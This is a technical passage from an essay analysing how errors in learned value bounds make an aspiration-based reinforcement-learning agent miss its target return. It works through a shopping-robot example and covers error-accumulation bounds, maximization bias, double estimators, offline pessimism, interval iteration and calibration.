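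Fujimoto and colleagues found this problem in experiments on standard benchmarks. They trained value functions to minimize the Bellman error directly, on data that a different policy had collected. These functions had almost no Bellman error on the dataset but large value errors on the same data. Even with a million transitions from the policy under evaluation, the method with the lowest Bellman error did not have the lowest value error. An agent's log therefore has to come from episodes that were not used to train its bounds, and in which it chose actions the way it does now. Older transitions still carry information about the residuals of particular actions, but they weight each residual by how often an earlier version of the agent took that action.

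## How the shift grows with the number of steps

The drift formula adds one contribution per step, so a residual that is negligible on a two-step shopping trip could matter a lot in a thousand-step task. How much it matters depends on whether the contributions only add up or also multiply one another.

### A limit proportional to the number of steps

Suppose that no residual is larger than ε in either direction and that clipping discards nothing. Each step contributes (1 − λ) b− + λ b+ to the drift. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two residuals and can't be larger than ε either. For T steps this gives

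|drift| ≤ T ε

If the length of the episode varies, its expected value replaces T. With a discount factor γ below 1, a contribution from t steps after the start counts only γ^t times, so

|drift| ≤ ε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε / (1 − γ)

however long the episode lasts. For γ = 0.99 the limit is 100 ε.

The drift therefore grows at most linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially. Rescaling multiplies any change in the aspiration by the width of the next state's range divided by the width of the action's range. When both bounds satisfy their Bellman equations, this ratio is always 1 on average (without discounting). For example, the ratio is 3/2 on a successful trip by public transport, and forty such steps in a row would multiply a change by about eleven million. But on a failed trip the range shrinks to a point and the ratio is 0, so the average is 2/3 × 3/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1. If an earlier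 error has raised the aspiration by half an apple, the expected return rises by half an apple, no matter how many steps follow.

With wrong bounds, the average ratio becomes 1 + (b+ − b−) / (Q+ − Q−). This ratio can exceed 1, in which case earlier shifts grow over the rest of the episode. The limit T ε already includes this growth, because a higher aspiration affects later contributions only by raising λ, which never exceeds 1.

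The guarantee is weaker if we know only that every estimated bound lies within η of the true one. A residual compares two estimates, and one may be too high while the other is too low, so it can reach 2η. The last step has only one estimate, so its residual is at most η. The total drift over T steps can therefore be as large as (2T − 1)η. It comes near this limit only if the errors keep changing sign between an action and the states it leads to. A constant offset of η shifts the return by only η.

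### Ten days of apples

The robot can again buy zero or one apple a day for ten days and should bring home five. Its lower bounds are now exact, but training has left each action's upper bound 0.1 above the sum it should equal, the day's reward plus the next day's upper bound. On the last day, the upper bound for buying an apple is 1.1 instead of 1. One day earlier, it is 1 + 1.1 + 0.1 = 2.2 instead of 2. The error grows by 0.1 for each day further back, so on the first day the robot's range appears to run from 0 to 11 instead of 0 to 10.

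If the robot buys an apple on the first day, its aspiration of 5 lies in a range from 1 to 11, so λ is 0.4. The next day's range runs from 0 to 9.9, so the robot passes an aspiration of 3.96 to the next day instead of 4. If it buys nothing, the first day's range is 0 to 10, λ is 0.5, and it passes 4.95 instead of 5. In both cases the loss is 0.1 × λ.

What happens next depends on how the robot chooses between acceptable actions. The table shows two robots. The early buyer buys an apple whenever its aspiration lies in the range for buying. The late buyer buys nothing whenever its aspiration lies in the range for buying nothing. On the last day, the range for buying is 1 to 1.1 and the range for buying nothing is 0 to 0.1. Neither contains the aspiration, so each robot mixes the two actions.

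| Day | Early buyer: aspiration | Apples | λ | Late buyer: aspiration | Apples | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1 | 0.40 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.96 | 1 | 0.33 | 4.95 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.89 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.13 | 4.83 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.16 | 4.76 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.67 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.59 | 1 | 0.76 |
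| 8 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 2.52 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 on average | 0.30 on average | 0.41 | 0.35 on average | 0.65 on average |
| Total | | 4.70 | 3.04 | | 4.35 | 6.52 |

The early buyer falls short by 0.30 apples and the late buyer by 0.65, a tenth of the sum of λ in each case. The late buyer falls further short because it puts off its purchases while the number of remaining days shrinks, so its aspiration stays closer to the upper bound, which has the error. With no error in the bounds, both robots would bring home exactly five apples.

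The shortfall can be at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 apple, whatever rule the robot uses to choose actions. It can reach this limit if the household asks for ten apples. The range for buying nothing on the first day appears to extend to 10, although the robot can then get only nine apples, so it may skip the day. From then on λ is 1 every day, and the robot comes home with nine apples. In a hundred-day version with the same residuals, the limit would be ten apples.

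### What maximizers lose

Maximizers also perform worse as errors accumulate. Approximate dynamic programming, which studies value functions too large to compute exactly, has theorems about the size of this effect. Most of them assume a discount factor below 1 and measure an error by its maximum over all states.

The simplest theorem gives a limit on the value error in terms of the residuals. A Bellman update replaces the value of each state with the best sum of expected reward and discounted next value that any action offers. It multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most the discount factor γ. If an update changes an estimate by at most ε in every state, the estimate's distance D from the optimal values is at most ε + γD, and therefore at most ε/(1 − γ). In the ten-day example, which has no discounting, ten residuals of 0.1 add up to an error of one apple in the first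 upper bound. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves a limit of the same form for planners that save computation by grouping similar states, where ε is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states in the same group.

A maximizer uses the values only to choose actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Singh and Yee proved in 1994 that if every value is within ε of the optimal one, a maximizer that acts greedily, always taking the action that looks best, loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For the proof, let L be the largest loss in any state. The agent may pick a wrong action because it overrates one next state and underrates another, which loses at most 2γε. It may also act imperfectly from the next state on, which adds at most γL. Solving L ≤ 2γε + γL for L gives the bound. In the survey's example,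 which corresponds to γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the values leads to a loss of up to 198%. The survey calls the bound pessimistic but finite.

The factor 2 comes from errors of opposite sign. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) proves a limit of 2ε times the expected number of steps for undiscounted tasks with costs instead of rewards, and shows that the factor cannot be smaller. Its worst case is a row of states, each with a zero-cost exit. The agent overestimates the cost of leaving by ε and underestimates the cost of the next state by ε. In every state, it therefore moves along the row at a cost of almost 2ε instead of taking the exit.

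A maximizer is better off when all errors point the same way. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) halves its limit for a maximizer whose estimates start at or below the optimal values and whose later errors all push them down. The condition must hold in every state, not just on average. An aspiration-based agent does not benefit, because residuals with the same sign cannot cancel, which brings its drift closest to the worst case.

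### Errors from repeated updates

Value iteration repeatedly applies a Bellman update to its value estimates. If each update adds an error of up to ε, the estimates end up within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. A policy that acts greedily on them can fall short of the optimal return by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times this bound, which gives the standard limit of 2γε/(1 − γ)².

This limit is so large that many researchers thought it too cautious for practical use. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, showed that approximate value iteration can reach it. In their example, an agent in a row of numbered states can move one state down without penalty or stay and receive a penalty. In round k, the error lowers the estimated value of state k by ε and raises that of state k + 1 by ε. Each round builds on the values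 from the last, so the errors accumulate along the row until staying in state k + 1 looks as good as leaving. An agent that breaks this tie by staying then receives the penalty at every step, forever.

Scherrer and Lesner avoid one factor of 1/(1 − γ) by letting the agent cycle through its last m policies, newest first. Each round produces a new greedy policy and computes values that closely match what the agent would get by following the newest policy for one step, then the one before it, and so on. These values may be a poor guide to what the agent would get by following the newest policy forever. For γ = 0.99 and m = 100, cycling lowers the limit by a factor of about 63. In their example, an agent that cycles through all its policies would incur the penalty only once, because the older policies all leave state k + 1. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate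 Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extended the result to a family of algorithms that includes value iteration, and constructed a task in which the improved limit is tight.

| Error of at most ε in | Quantity limited | Limit | For γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Bellman equation, in every state | error of the values | ε/(1 − γ) | 100 ε |
| the values, in every state | loss of the greedy policy | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 198 ε |
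| every round of value iteration | loss of the last greedy policy | 2γε/(1 − γ)² | 19,800 ε |
| every round of value iteration | loss when cycling through all the policies of a long run | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 198 ε |

All four limits become infinite as γ approaches 1. Heydari (2014), in *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors*, treats undiscounted control problems by assuming that the error in a state is at most a fixed fraction of a cost that falls to zero at the goal. The approximate values then lie between the exact values of two modified problems, one with slightly higher costs and one with slightly lower. Similarly, if an aspiration-based agent's rewards are never negative and each residual is at most a fraction c of that step's expected reward, the drift is at most c times the expected return, regardless of the number of steps.

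### What carries over to an aspiration-based agent

The theorems about greedy policies bound how far a policy's return can fall below the best attainable return, which an aspiration-based agent does not try to reach. Ranking the actions correctly is enough for a maximizer but not for this agent.

The agent's aspiration is in effect a forecast of its own return, and the drift is the error in that forecast. The relevant theorem is therefore about estimating the value of a fixed policy. For that problem, *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) gives the limit ε/(1 − γ), the same as for the drift. The factor of 2 is missing because the forecast doesn't depend on finding the best action.

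Scherrer also found that computing a near-optimal cycle of policies has a slightly better guarantee than estimating the value of one fixed policy, γε/(1 − γ) instead of ε/(1 − γ). For this result he measured an error function by its spread, the difference between its largest and smallest values, because adding a constant to all values doesn't change which action looks best. An aspiration-based agent can't use this measure, because a constant offset has a spread of zero but shifts the agent's return by its full size.

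### A network that has not converged

The squared factor can nevertheless return if an agent learns its bounds in rounds. Suppose each round fits the new bounds to within ε of a Bellman update of the old ones. Here ε measures the mismatch between two successive versions of the network. But an agent that uses only the latest version throughout an episode needs that version to be consistent with itself, and

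residual of the latest version ≤ ε + γ × (largest change in the last round)

If the last round changed nothing, the residual is at most ε and the drift stays below ε/(1 − γ). If the errors keep moving from state to state, as in Scherrer and Lesner's example, the network may never settle. The change in a round is at most γ times the previous change plus 2ε, so in the long run it can be as large as 2ε/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the inequality gives a residual of up to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). The bound on the drift is then (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this is 19,900ε instead of 100ε.

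*Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) derives a similar limit for the residual left after many rounds, 2(1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ), when each update has an error of at most δ. Getting from the residual to the drift requires dividing by 1 − γ once more, so the denominator is again (1 − γ)².

Scherrer and Lesner's remedy also has a counterpart here. The agent could store older versions of its network and move back one version at each step. It would take the first action's bounds from the latest version, the next state's bounds from the version before, and so on. Each residual would then involve only the two versions that training had fitted to each other, and the limit would return to ε/(1 − γ). The agent would need to store one version for each step of the episode.

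A planner gets the same benefit without storing old networks. *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, which sets out SatisfIA's decision rule, includes the time step in the description of the state, so each day has its own bounds, which the planner computes from the next day's.

### The cost of unfamiliar states

All these limits depend on the largest residual in any state, but a network normally learns by reducing an average squared error, which can be small even if a few states have large errors. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, noted that such least-squares fits are incompatible with most convergence analyses. They minimized the largest error instead, which they could do efficiently because their tasks break down into parts that interact only locally. Petrik (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming By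 Minimizing Distributionally Robust Bounds*, objected that guarantees based on the largest error are conservative and that methods built on them often perform poorly in practice.

Rémi Munos found a way to use average errors. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) restates his 2007 lemma, which bounds the value error separately for each state and action. An error from an earlier round counts only to the extent that the optimal policy and the greedy policies of later rounds lead to the state and action where it occurred. Errors from early rounds also count less because each further round multiplies them by γ.

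To apply such a result to training data, one has to know how the states the agent visits differ from those in the data. Petrik describes a standard assumption, the concentration coefficient. It is a number C such that no action makes any next state more than C times as likely as it is under some reference distribution. For the drift, the training data can serve as the reference. If at every step the agent encounters each combination of state and action at most C times as often as it occurs in the data, then

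|drift| ≤ T C × (average size of the residuals in the data)

where the size at each transition is that of the larger of the two residuals. If one knows only the root mean square of the residuals, the factor is √C instead of C.

Suppose that only 1% of the morning trips in the robot's training data used public transport, and that the robot's upper bound for public transport is 5 apples instead of 4. All other residuals are zero, so the average residual over the morning trips is 0.01 apples. A robot that now takes public transport every morning has C = 100, which raises the limit for this step to one apple. With an aspiration of 2.5, it falls short by a sixth of an apple. The root mean square residual is 0.1, and multiplying it by √100 also gives a limit of one apple.

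C is itself a worst case, so one very unfamiliar state can make it huge. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2010 that, for maximizers, the mean square of the ratio is enough. The mean square over the data equals the average of the ratio over the agent's own visits, so a state the agent rarely enters adds little.

Errors can also average out over the rounds of training. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2010) proposes an algorithm for maximizers. Its guarantee depends on the average error over all rounds rather than on the largest error in any round, so random sampling errors with mean zero fade as training continues. But an error that a network makes in the same direction every time would remain.

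An aspiration-based agent may visit many unfamiliar states because it behaves like neither of its reference policies. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* offers this as an untested explanation for poor results in a small grid world. The network for the lower bound seemed to have learned mainly from long stays in one corner, and the network for the upper bound from walks to the exit. The post suggests training both networks further while the aspiration-based agent chooses the actions. This would bring C close to 1, but only for the aspirations used in training, since a different aspiration can lead the agent to other states.

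### Certified bounds

An agent with a model of the task can limit the drift before it acts. If the task contains loops, the planner has to repeat its updates instead of making a single backward pass, and ordinary value iteration doesn't show how far the current values are from the true ones.

Interval iteration solves this by approaching the true values from both sides. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes the method for computing the probability of reaching a goal. The program starts with two sets of values, one certainly too low and the other certainly too high, and applies the same Bellman update to both. Each update can only raise the low values and lower the high ones, and the true values always lie between them. The two sets may never meet if the agent can circle forever within a group of states, so the program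 has to simplify such groups first.

Suppose the robot is at a bus stop and, each time it tries to reach the market, succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the stop. It will get to the market eventually, so its true range is 3 to 6 apples. If we start from values of 0 and 6 at the stop, then after three updates we know that the greatest expected return lies between 5.25 and 6 and the least between 2.625 and 3.375.

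The robot could use any numbers from these two intervals as its bounds. If the intervals are at most w wide in every state, no bound error exceeds w. The drift is then at most (2T − 1) w, where T is now the expected number of steps. A planner can keep updating until this limit is small enough for the task.

A better choice is to use the inner ends of the intervals, which are 3.375 and 5.25 here. The robot then computes the range for trying the bus from these numbers and the market's range:

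lower bound: 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 3.375 = 3.1875

upper bound: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 5.25 = 5.625

The residuals are zero because the action's bounds come directly from the bounds of the next states, and clipping discards nothing because the action's range contains the whole range of the state. The robot's average return therefore equals its target for any target from 3.375 to 5.25, even though its upper bound at the stop is 0.75 apples too low. For a target of 4.5, λ is about 0.54, and the next aspiration is 4.62 at the market or 4.38 back at the stop, which averages 4.5. But the robot must refuse targets near the ends of its true range.

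This works because the ranges satisfy two conditions that Dima and colleagues state for several quantities at once. Mixtures of the actions' ranges must cover the state's range, and the average of the reward plus the next state's range must cover the action's range. If states can repeat, the episode must also be certain to end. A robot that could wait at the stop forever could keep an aspiration of 4.5 without ever buying any apples.

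Others can check such values without repeating the computation. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) proves, for rewards that are never negative, that a set of values is a valid upper bound if a single Bellman update doesn't raise any of them. Applied to the least expected return, this test certifies the inner end of the interval, such as the 3.375 above. The reverse test isn't enough for lower bounds, because two states that lead to each other can pass it even when both values are too high. For lower bounds on the least expected return, the certificate also includes two numbers per state and a set of states. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) narrows the intervals by guessing a value between the two ends and checking whether it is too low or too high.

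These methods certify bounds only for the model, and the model's probabilities may be wrong. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies interval iteration to models that give each probability only as a range. For every action, its algorithm uses the least favourable probabilities within the ranges, which gives a maximizer a guaranteed lower bound on its value. An aspiration-based agent also has to know how far favourable probabilities could push it above its target. For example, the earlier robot wants 2.5 apples and plans with a probability of 1/2 that public transport arrives in time. If it knows that the true probability is between 1/2 and 2/3, it can calculate before leaving home that its drift will be between zero and 5/6 of an apple.

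## When errors cancel and when they add up in one direction

The drift reaches the limit T ε only if every residual has its greatest possible size and the same sign. Learned bounds usually have residuals of both signs, so much of the drift cancels. How much is left depends on where the errors come from, because some common sources always produce errors of the same sign.

### Drift that repeats from run to run, and from episode to episode

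Suppose a hundred households each train a robot that can buy zero or one apple a day for a hundred days and should bring home fifty. Training involves chance, so the residuals differ from robot to robot. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) models the residuals of a value estimate as random noise across training runs, with mean zero, standard deviation ε and little correlation between steps. The error in the value estimate is the sum of all later residuals, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps.

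The same calculation works for the drift. If the residuals of the two bounds are independent of each other and from step to step, one step contributes a random amount with the standard deviation

ε × √((1 − λ)² + λ²)

which lies between 0.71 ε and ε. Over T steps, the typical drift is between 0.71 ε√T and ε√T, provided the residuals hardly affect λ. For ε = 0.1 apples and a hundred days, this is 0.7 to 1 apple, against a limit of ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, the typical drift never exceeds about 7 ε, compared with 100 ε in the worst case.

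The drift averages close to zero across the hundred robots. But each household has only one robot, whose residuals stay the same once training ends. Over many episodes, the luck of single episodes averages out but the drift remains, so a robot that averages 49 apples will go on averaging 49.

A household could train several networks and let the robot pick one at random before each episode. The expected drift is then the average of the networks' separate drifts, so with K independent networks its typical size falls by a factor of √K. This doesn't reduce errors that all the networks share.

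Square-root growth also depends on the residuals being nearly independent along the path. A network tends to make similar errors in similar states. If both bounds have the same residual of +0.1 or −0.1 for ten days at a time, each ten-day block shifts the return by one apple, and the typical drift over a hundred days is 3.2 apples. Xu and colleagues note that negative correlation can make errors grow more slowly than √T. If every residual has the same sign and its size doesn't depend on the horizon, the error is proportional to T. Going from a hundred days to four hundred then quadruples the drift instead of doubling it.

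### Which way the return moves

To isolate the direction of the shift, suppose the road to the market has ten stages where the robot has no decisions to make. At the market, it can buy any number of apples from zero to six. It knows the market's range exactly, but each stage adds an error of 0.1 apples to one or both of its bounds. The last three columns show the robot's expected return for three different targets.

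| Error added at each stage | Range at the start | Target 1 | Target 3 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Upper bound too high | 0 to 7 | 0.86 | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Upper bound too low | 0 to 5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Both bounds too low | −1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Range too wide at both ends | −1 to 7 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Range too narrow at both ends | 1 to 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

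When the range is too wide at both ends, each stage has the residuals b+ = −ε and b− = +ε. It changes the expected return by

(1 − λ) ε − λ ε = ε (1 − 2λ)

With a target of 5, λ is 6/8 at every stage, so each stage loses 0.05 apples and the robot ends up half an apple short. With a target of 1 it ends up half an apple over, and a target of 3 is unaffected. The error therefore pulls targets towards the middle of the range, here reducing their distance from 3 by a quarter. If the range is too narrow, the error pushes targets away from the middle.

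If the robot also makes decisions on the way, λ can change from step to step, as it did for the early and the late buyer, so even a target in the middle can drift.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

The upper bound for a state is the largest of the estimates for its actions. If these estimates have random errors, the largest tends to be too high. With three equally good actions and independent, normally distributed errors, it exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten actions, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations. *Maxmin Q-learning* similarly notes that having more actions makes it more likely that one estimate is high by chance. The lower bound is the smallest estimate, so it is too low by the same amount on average.

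Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a prime reason Q-learning often failed with approximate values. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they proved that an overestimate of γc prevents Q-learning from finding the best policy if γ > 1/(1 + c). This makes sense for a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The condition is equivalent to γ(1 + c) > 1, which means an action that leaves the goal one step away looks better than the action that reaches it. For γ = 0.99, this happens when c exceeds about 0.01.

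In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that deep Q-networks substantially overestimated values in only some of the Atari games tested. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the overestimates also spread to earlier states.

This spreading does not itself harm an aspiration-based agent, because bounds that rise together leave no residual. The original errors cause the drift, and only if the agent takes an action whose estimate is wrong.

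Maximization bias does produce one-sided residuals if the agent acts on different estimates from those it was trained with. Suppose a designer trains many networks and averages their estimates to remove the noise. At a market with three equally good stalls, the averaged estimates for the stalls are nearly correct. But during training, each network computed the value of the trip to the market from the largest of its own noisy stall estimates. The averaged estimate for the trip is therefore still 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the corresponding lower bound is too low by the same amount. The range is then too wide at both ends, the case in which high targets fall short and low targets overshoot. Letting the robot pick one network per episode avoids this problem, because the robot then acts on the same estimates that network was trained with.

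### Values that are still too low

A neural network's outputs usually start near zero, so if rewards are never negative, the bounds start too low and rise as information about later rewards spreads back to earlier states.

Suppose a designer trains the ten-day robot by value iteration, starting from zero, and stops after five rounds. The estimates then include at most five days of rewards, so the upper bound on the first day is 5 instead of 10. A robot with a target of 5 apples treats 5 as the most it can get, so it buys an apple every day and brings home ten. On each of the first five days, b+ is 1 and λ is 1, which accounts for the five extra apples. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* briefly mentions a similar fault, in which values that were too low made an agent underestimate what it could achieve.

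Some errors of this kind persist even when training has settled. Xu and colleagues give the example of a network whose values are shrunk towards zero, which leaves a residual proportional to the value at every step. In an aspiration-based agent, the residuals of the two bounds are then b− = κQ− and b+ = κQ+, where κ measures the strength of the shrinkage. Their weighted average is

(1 − λ) κQ− + λ κQ+ = κ e_a

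so each step adds κ times the current aspiration to the return. With κ = 1% and a target of 5, the early buyer brings home 5.16 apples on average and the late buyer 5.37. The late buyer overshoots further because its aspiration stays high for longer.

Shrunken values lead the agent to a return further from zero than its target, so the direction of the error depends on the sign of the rewards. The return ends up above the target if rewards are positive, and below it if rewards, and therefore aspirations, are negative.

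### Deliberate pessimism

An agent that learns offline works from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't try out new actions. Many offline methods therefore deliberately underestimate the value of actions that the records hardly cover. This helps keep a maximizer from choosing an unfamiliar action only because its estimate happens to be too high.

The same precaution makes an aspiration-based agent overshoot. If a penalty c lowers only the upper bound of an action, taking that action adds λc to the expected return. If the penalty lowers both bounds, taking the action adds the full c, whatever the target. A designer might instead lower the upper bound and raise the lower one, so that the agent relies only on results it is sure of. This caution makes the agent's behaviour more extreme, because the range is then too narrow at both ends. On the ten-stage road, the robot gets six apples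 when it should get five and none when it should get one.

The penalty does no harm as long as the agent keeps to actions that the records cover well.

### Long chains of estimates

Q-learning fits each estimate partly to the estimate for the next step. This bootstrapping can carry errors of either sign, in either bound, back along the whole episode. When λ = 1, an agent's drift equals the error of its upper bound with the sign reversed, so experiments on value errors indicate how much an aspiration-based agent could drift.

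Xu and colleagues measured these errors on a "combination lock", a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1, so the exact values are known. They trained networks on recorded sequences for a million updates, without collecting more, and compared the estimates for all states and actions with the exact values. As the number of states increased from 512 to 4,096, the root mean square error of ordinary one-step learning grew by three orders of magnitude.

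This increase is far larger than accumulation alone can explain. With eight times as many steps, residuals of a fixed size would increase the error about eightfold if they all had the same sign, and less than threefold if they were independent. So the residuals must have grown more than a hundredfold. One likely reason is that training was too short. The learning targets come from a slowly changing copy of the network, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. At that rate, a change needs about 200 updates to travel back one state and about 800,000 to travel back 4,096 states.

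An earlier experiment on the same kind of lock showed that the training loss does not reveal the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used locks with 256 to 4,096 states to compare one-step learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses the next estimate, so that errors pass through 64 times fewer estimates. The two methods matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true values, and their errors increased with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

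Longer targets introduce a one-sided error of their own, because the recorded actions may be worse than the best ones. Xu and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the mean square error at the first state, with n recorded steps per target:

(T/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × T² × A²

Here L is the mean squared training error, and A is the average value lost by taking a recorded action instead of following the policy the agent is evaluating. The first term comes from random residuals and shrinks as n increases. The second comes from poor actions in the records, which all lower the estimate. In an aspiration-based agent, these actions would make the upper bound too low and the return too high. Similarly, recorded actions better than the worst available would make the lower bound too high.

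To test this, Xu and colleagues replaced some of the recorded actions in the lock with wrong ones. Across the four levels of corruption, an average of 88% to 25% of the 64-step sequences still contained no wrong actions. Any corruption made the 64-step method very inaccurate but did not affect one-step learning. Their own method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. On the corrupted data, it had smaller errors than both other methods at every horizon. In a later experiment on simulated robots, 77% of its targets covered only one step, and none covered more than six.

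Root mean square errors measure how far off the values are, but not whether they are too high or too low, which determines whether an aspiration-based agent overshoots or falls short. Xu and colleagues' rule is designed for upper bounds, so to learn a lower bound, an agent would have to reverse it and extend a target only through actions that look at least as bad as the alternatives.

### Does a non-maximizing agent escape the optimizer's curse?

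Decision analysts call maximization bias the optimizer's curse, where the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. An agent that doesn't look for the highest estimate may still be affected.

Errors in the bounds barely change the agent's average return if it chooses its actions without regard to those errors. Suppose a robot can buy a bag of six apples at any of three stalls, or buy nothing, and it estimates that the bags hold 7, 6 and 5 apples. With a target of 3 apples, it picks a stall at random and buys there with a probability of 3/7, 1/2 or 3/5, so it brings home 3.06 apples on average. The small surplus arises because underestimating a bag raises the probability of buying by more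 than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In general, if both bounds of an action have independent errors with variance σ², the average shift across training runs is about (2λ − 1) σ²/W, where W is the width of the action's range and λ is the target's position in that range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. This shift is small as long as the errors are small compared with the range.

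Errors stop cancelling near the edge of the range. For a target of 6, the stall with the estimate of 5 no longer qualifies as the high action. The robot has to choose between a stall whose estimate is accurate and one whose estimate is too high, and it averages 5.57 apples. It can't make up the shortfall because no stall sells more than six. Errors can only lower the expected return at the true upper end of the range and only raise it at the true lower end.

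Estimation errors can also mislead an agent in the middle of the range if it picks an action because the action's estimated value matches the target. Dumas's first algorithm, for example, chose an action whose estimate equalled the target, if there was one, and otherwise mixed the two actions with the nearest estimates above and below it.

Suppose a market has many vendors whose bags contain m apples on average, with a standard deviation of τ between vendors. The robot's estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ. If both distributions are normal and the robot goes to a vendor whose estimate equals its target e, it can expect

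m + (e − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

apples. With m = 3 and τ = σ = 1, a target of 5 yields four apples on average and a target of 1 yields two. A bag with five apples is unusual, so an estimate of 5 is often an overestimate for a more ordinary bag. The effect vanishes for a target of 3 and grows as the target becomes more unusual. A satisficer that accepts any estimate above a threshold has a related problem, because the errors of the estimates it accepts are positive on average.

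Combining two well-tested actions can therefore be better than choosing a less familiar one that seems to fit the target exactly. If the robot knows from long experience that one vendor sells bags of six apples, it can buy a bag there with probability 5/6 and get the five apples it wants on average.

Whether choosing actions by safety criteria protects against the curse depends on how the agent computes those criteria. Criteria that don't use the value estimates may well be unrelated to the errors. But a criterion that favours actions with a narrow estimated range would favour actions whose ranges were estimated too narrowly, and would push the return away from the middle.

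### Double estimators

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. It uses one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the error in the value does not affect the choice and averages zero.

Double estimators remove the overestimate but can leave an underestimate. Suppose two stalls sell bags of six and five apples, and every estimate is one apple too high or too low with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates averages 6.25, which puts the upper bound a quarter of an apple too high. If we instead use one set of estimates to choose the stall and a second set to value it, we choose the wrong stall a quarter of the time. The value then averages 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 5 = 5.75, which is a quarter of an apple too low. For the lower bound the signs are reversed, so double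 estimators replace a range that is too wide with one that is too narrow.

In deep networks the two sets of estimates are rarely independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's Double DQN uses the current network to select an action and the slowly changing copy to evaluate it, but the copy has many of the same errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* says that this only partly reduces the bias. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) finds that in Thrun and Schwartz's model, double Q-learning with approximation errors has several approximate fixed points, which are values that further training would hardly change. Two robots trained on the same task could therefore settle on different bounds and keep different drifts.

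When an aspiration-based agent uses two separate sets of estimates, the second set may value the best action more highly than the first set values any action. If the agent passes on a target based on the second set but chooses its actions with the first, clipping can lower the target.

A better design would use the first set to pick the candidate actions and the second to compute the mixing probability, λ and the next aspiration. The errors that affect the return would then be independent of those that affected the choice. But the second set might put both candidates on the same side of the target, and having to choose another pair for this reason would bring back some of the selection effect. A second set of estimates also cannot correct errors that both sets share, such as values shrunk towards zero.

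### Calibration

A different remedy corrects the estimates after training, whatever caused their errors. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the value function v of a fixed policy and groups states by their predicted value. The function is calibrated if the average residual in every group is zero:

E[ r + γ v(s′) − v(s) | v(s) ] = 0

Calibrating a function means replacing each predicted value with a corrected one, with the same correction for all states that have the same prediction. In the ten-day task where every bound is one apple too high, calibration would first lower the values for the last day, where the residual is. That would create a residual on the ninth day, so that day's values would have to be lowered too, and so on until the offset was gone from all ten days.

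Calibration can't distinguish between states that the original function gave the same estimate. Suppose two markets both have an estimated upper bound of 5 apples, but their true bounds are 6 and 4. If both are equally common in the data, the average error is zero, so calibration leaves the estimate at 5. If a safety criterion makes the robot always choose the quieter market, and that market's true bound is 4, the robot falls short by λ apples.

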